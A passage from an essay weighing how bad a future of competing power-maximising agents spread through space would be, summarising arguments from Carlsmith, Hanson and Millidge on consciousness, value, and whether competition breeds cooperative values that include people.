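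Much of this control would be unnecessary if physics made it easy for settlements to defend themselves. A government might then need to supervise only the first launches, so that actors with different values got a fair start. If settlements couldn't protect themselves, it might have to police every one of them for as long as civilisation lasted.

### How bad a world of power-maximisers would be

The case for accepting such control depends on how bad the alternative is. In the bleakest view, unlimited competition removes everything that doesn't help an agent grow. Carlsmith compares consciousness to the holidays that a very demanding employer refuses to give. Assadi cites a similar possibility from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose the ability to have experiences because it doesn't help them compete economically. The universe would then be full of activity that nobody experienced. It could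 also be worse than an empty universe if suffering turned out to be useful.

Carlsmith thinks this may understate the value of such a world. Power-maximisers that had to build spaceships and outwit each other would need great intelligence and would keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might be as varied as the species in a rainforest. Hanson expects frontier colonists to find value and happiness in their hard lives, as people living at subsistence level have done. Carlsmith still thinks the outcome would not be good enough to aim for, because it remains quite plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible. Even a fairly pleasant version could be an existential catastrophe if it fell drastically short of what was possible.

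Millidge makes a more hopeful argument from the origins of human values. Our ancestors competed for scarce food and territory for millions of years, and the traits they evolved include friendship, curiosity and a sense of justice. He explains that cooperative groups had an advantage but still needed a way to deal with cheats. Affection holds a group together, and anger makes its members punish those who exploit it. People later turned these impulses into ideas such as duty and honour and taught them to their children. Other social animals have similar impulses, so Millidge thinks competing AI agents might also develop values we would recognise.

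He also doubts that competition would leave only one kind of agent. Plankton compete fiercely in much the same water, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in exploiting or resisting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Cooperative values develop only under certain conditions, and Millidge names several that AI agents might not meet. The agents must have roughly equal power, have something to gain from each other, and deal with each other repeatedly, remembering who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An agent that could calculate exactly when theft would benefit it might not need the rule.

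These conditions seem least likely to hold at the frontier. Hanson's leading colonists rarely interact, and a message to the nearest neighbour could take years. They are also selected only for speed, so he expects them to become alike. Settlers far behind the front would have more reason to build a reputation, because they would deal with the same neighbours for millions of years. Millidge's argument is therefore most applicable to these settlers, if it applies in space at all.

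Readers of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation is not the same as caring. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful will stop when it no longer is, whereas a person who values a friend for the friend's own sake will stay loyal even then. One reader compared such agents to companies, which keep agreements and guard their reputations, and said that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another, like Hendrycks, pointed to how people treat other animals.

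Millidge largely accepted this. He replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so reliably, and that cooperation among AI agents doesn't have to include people. His argument therefore gives some reason to hope that a universe of competing agents would contain things of value, but much less reason to expect that people would be there to share them.
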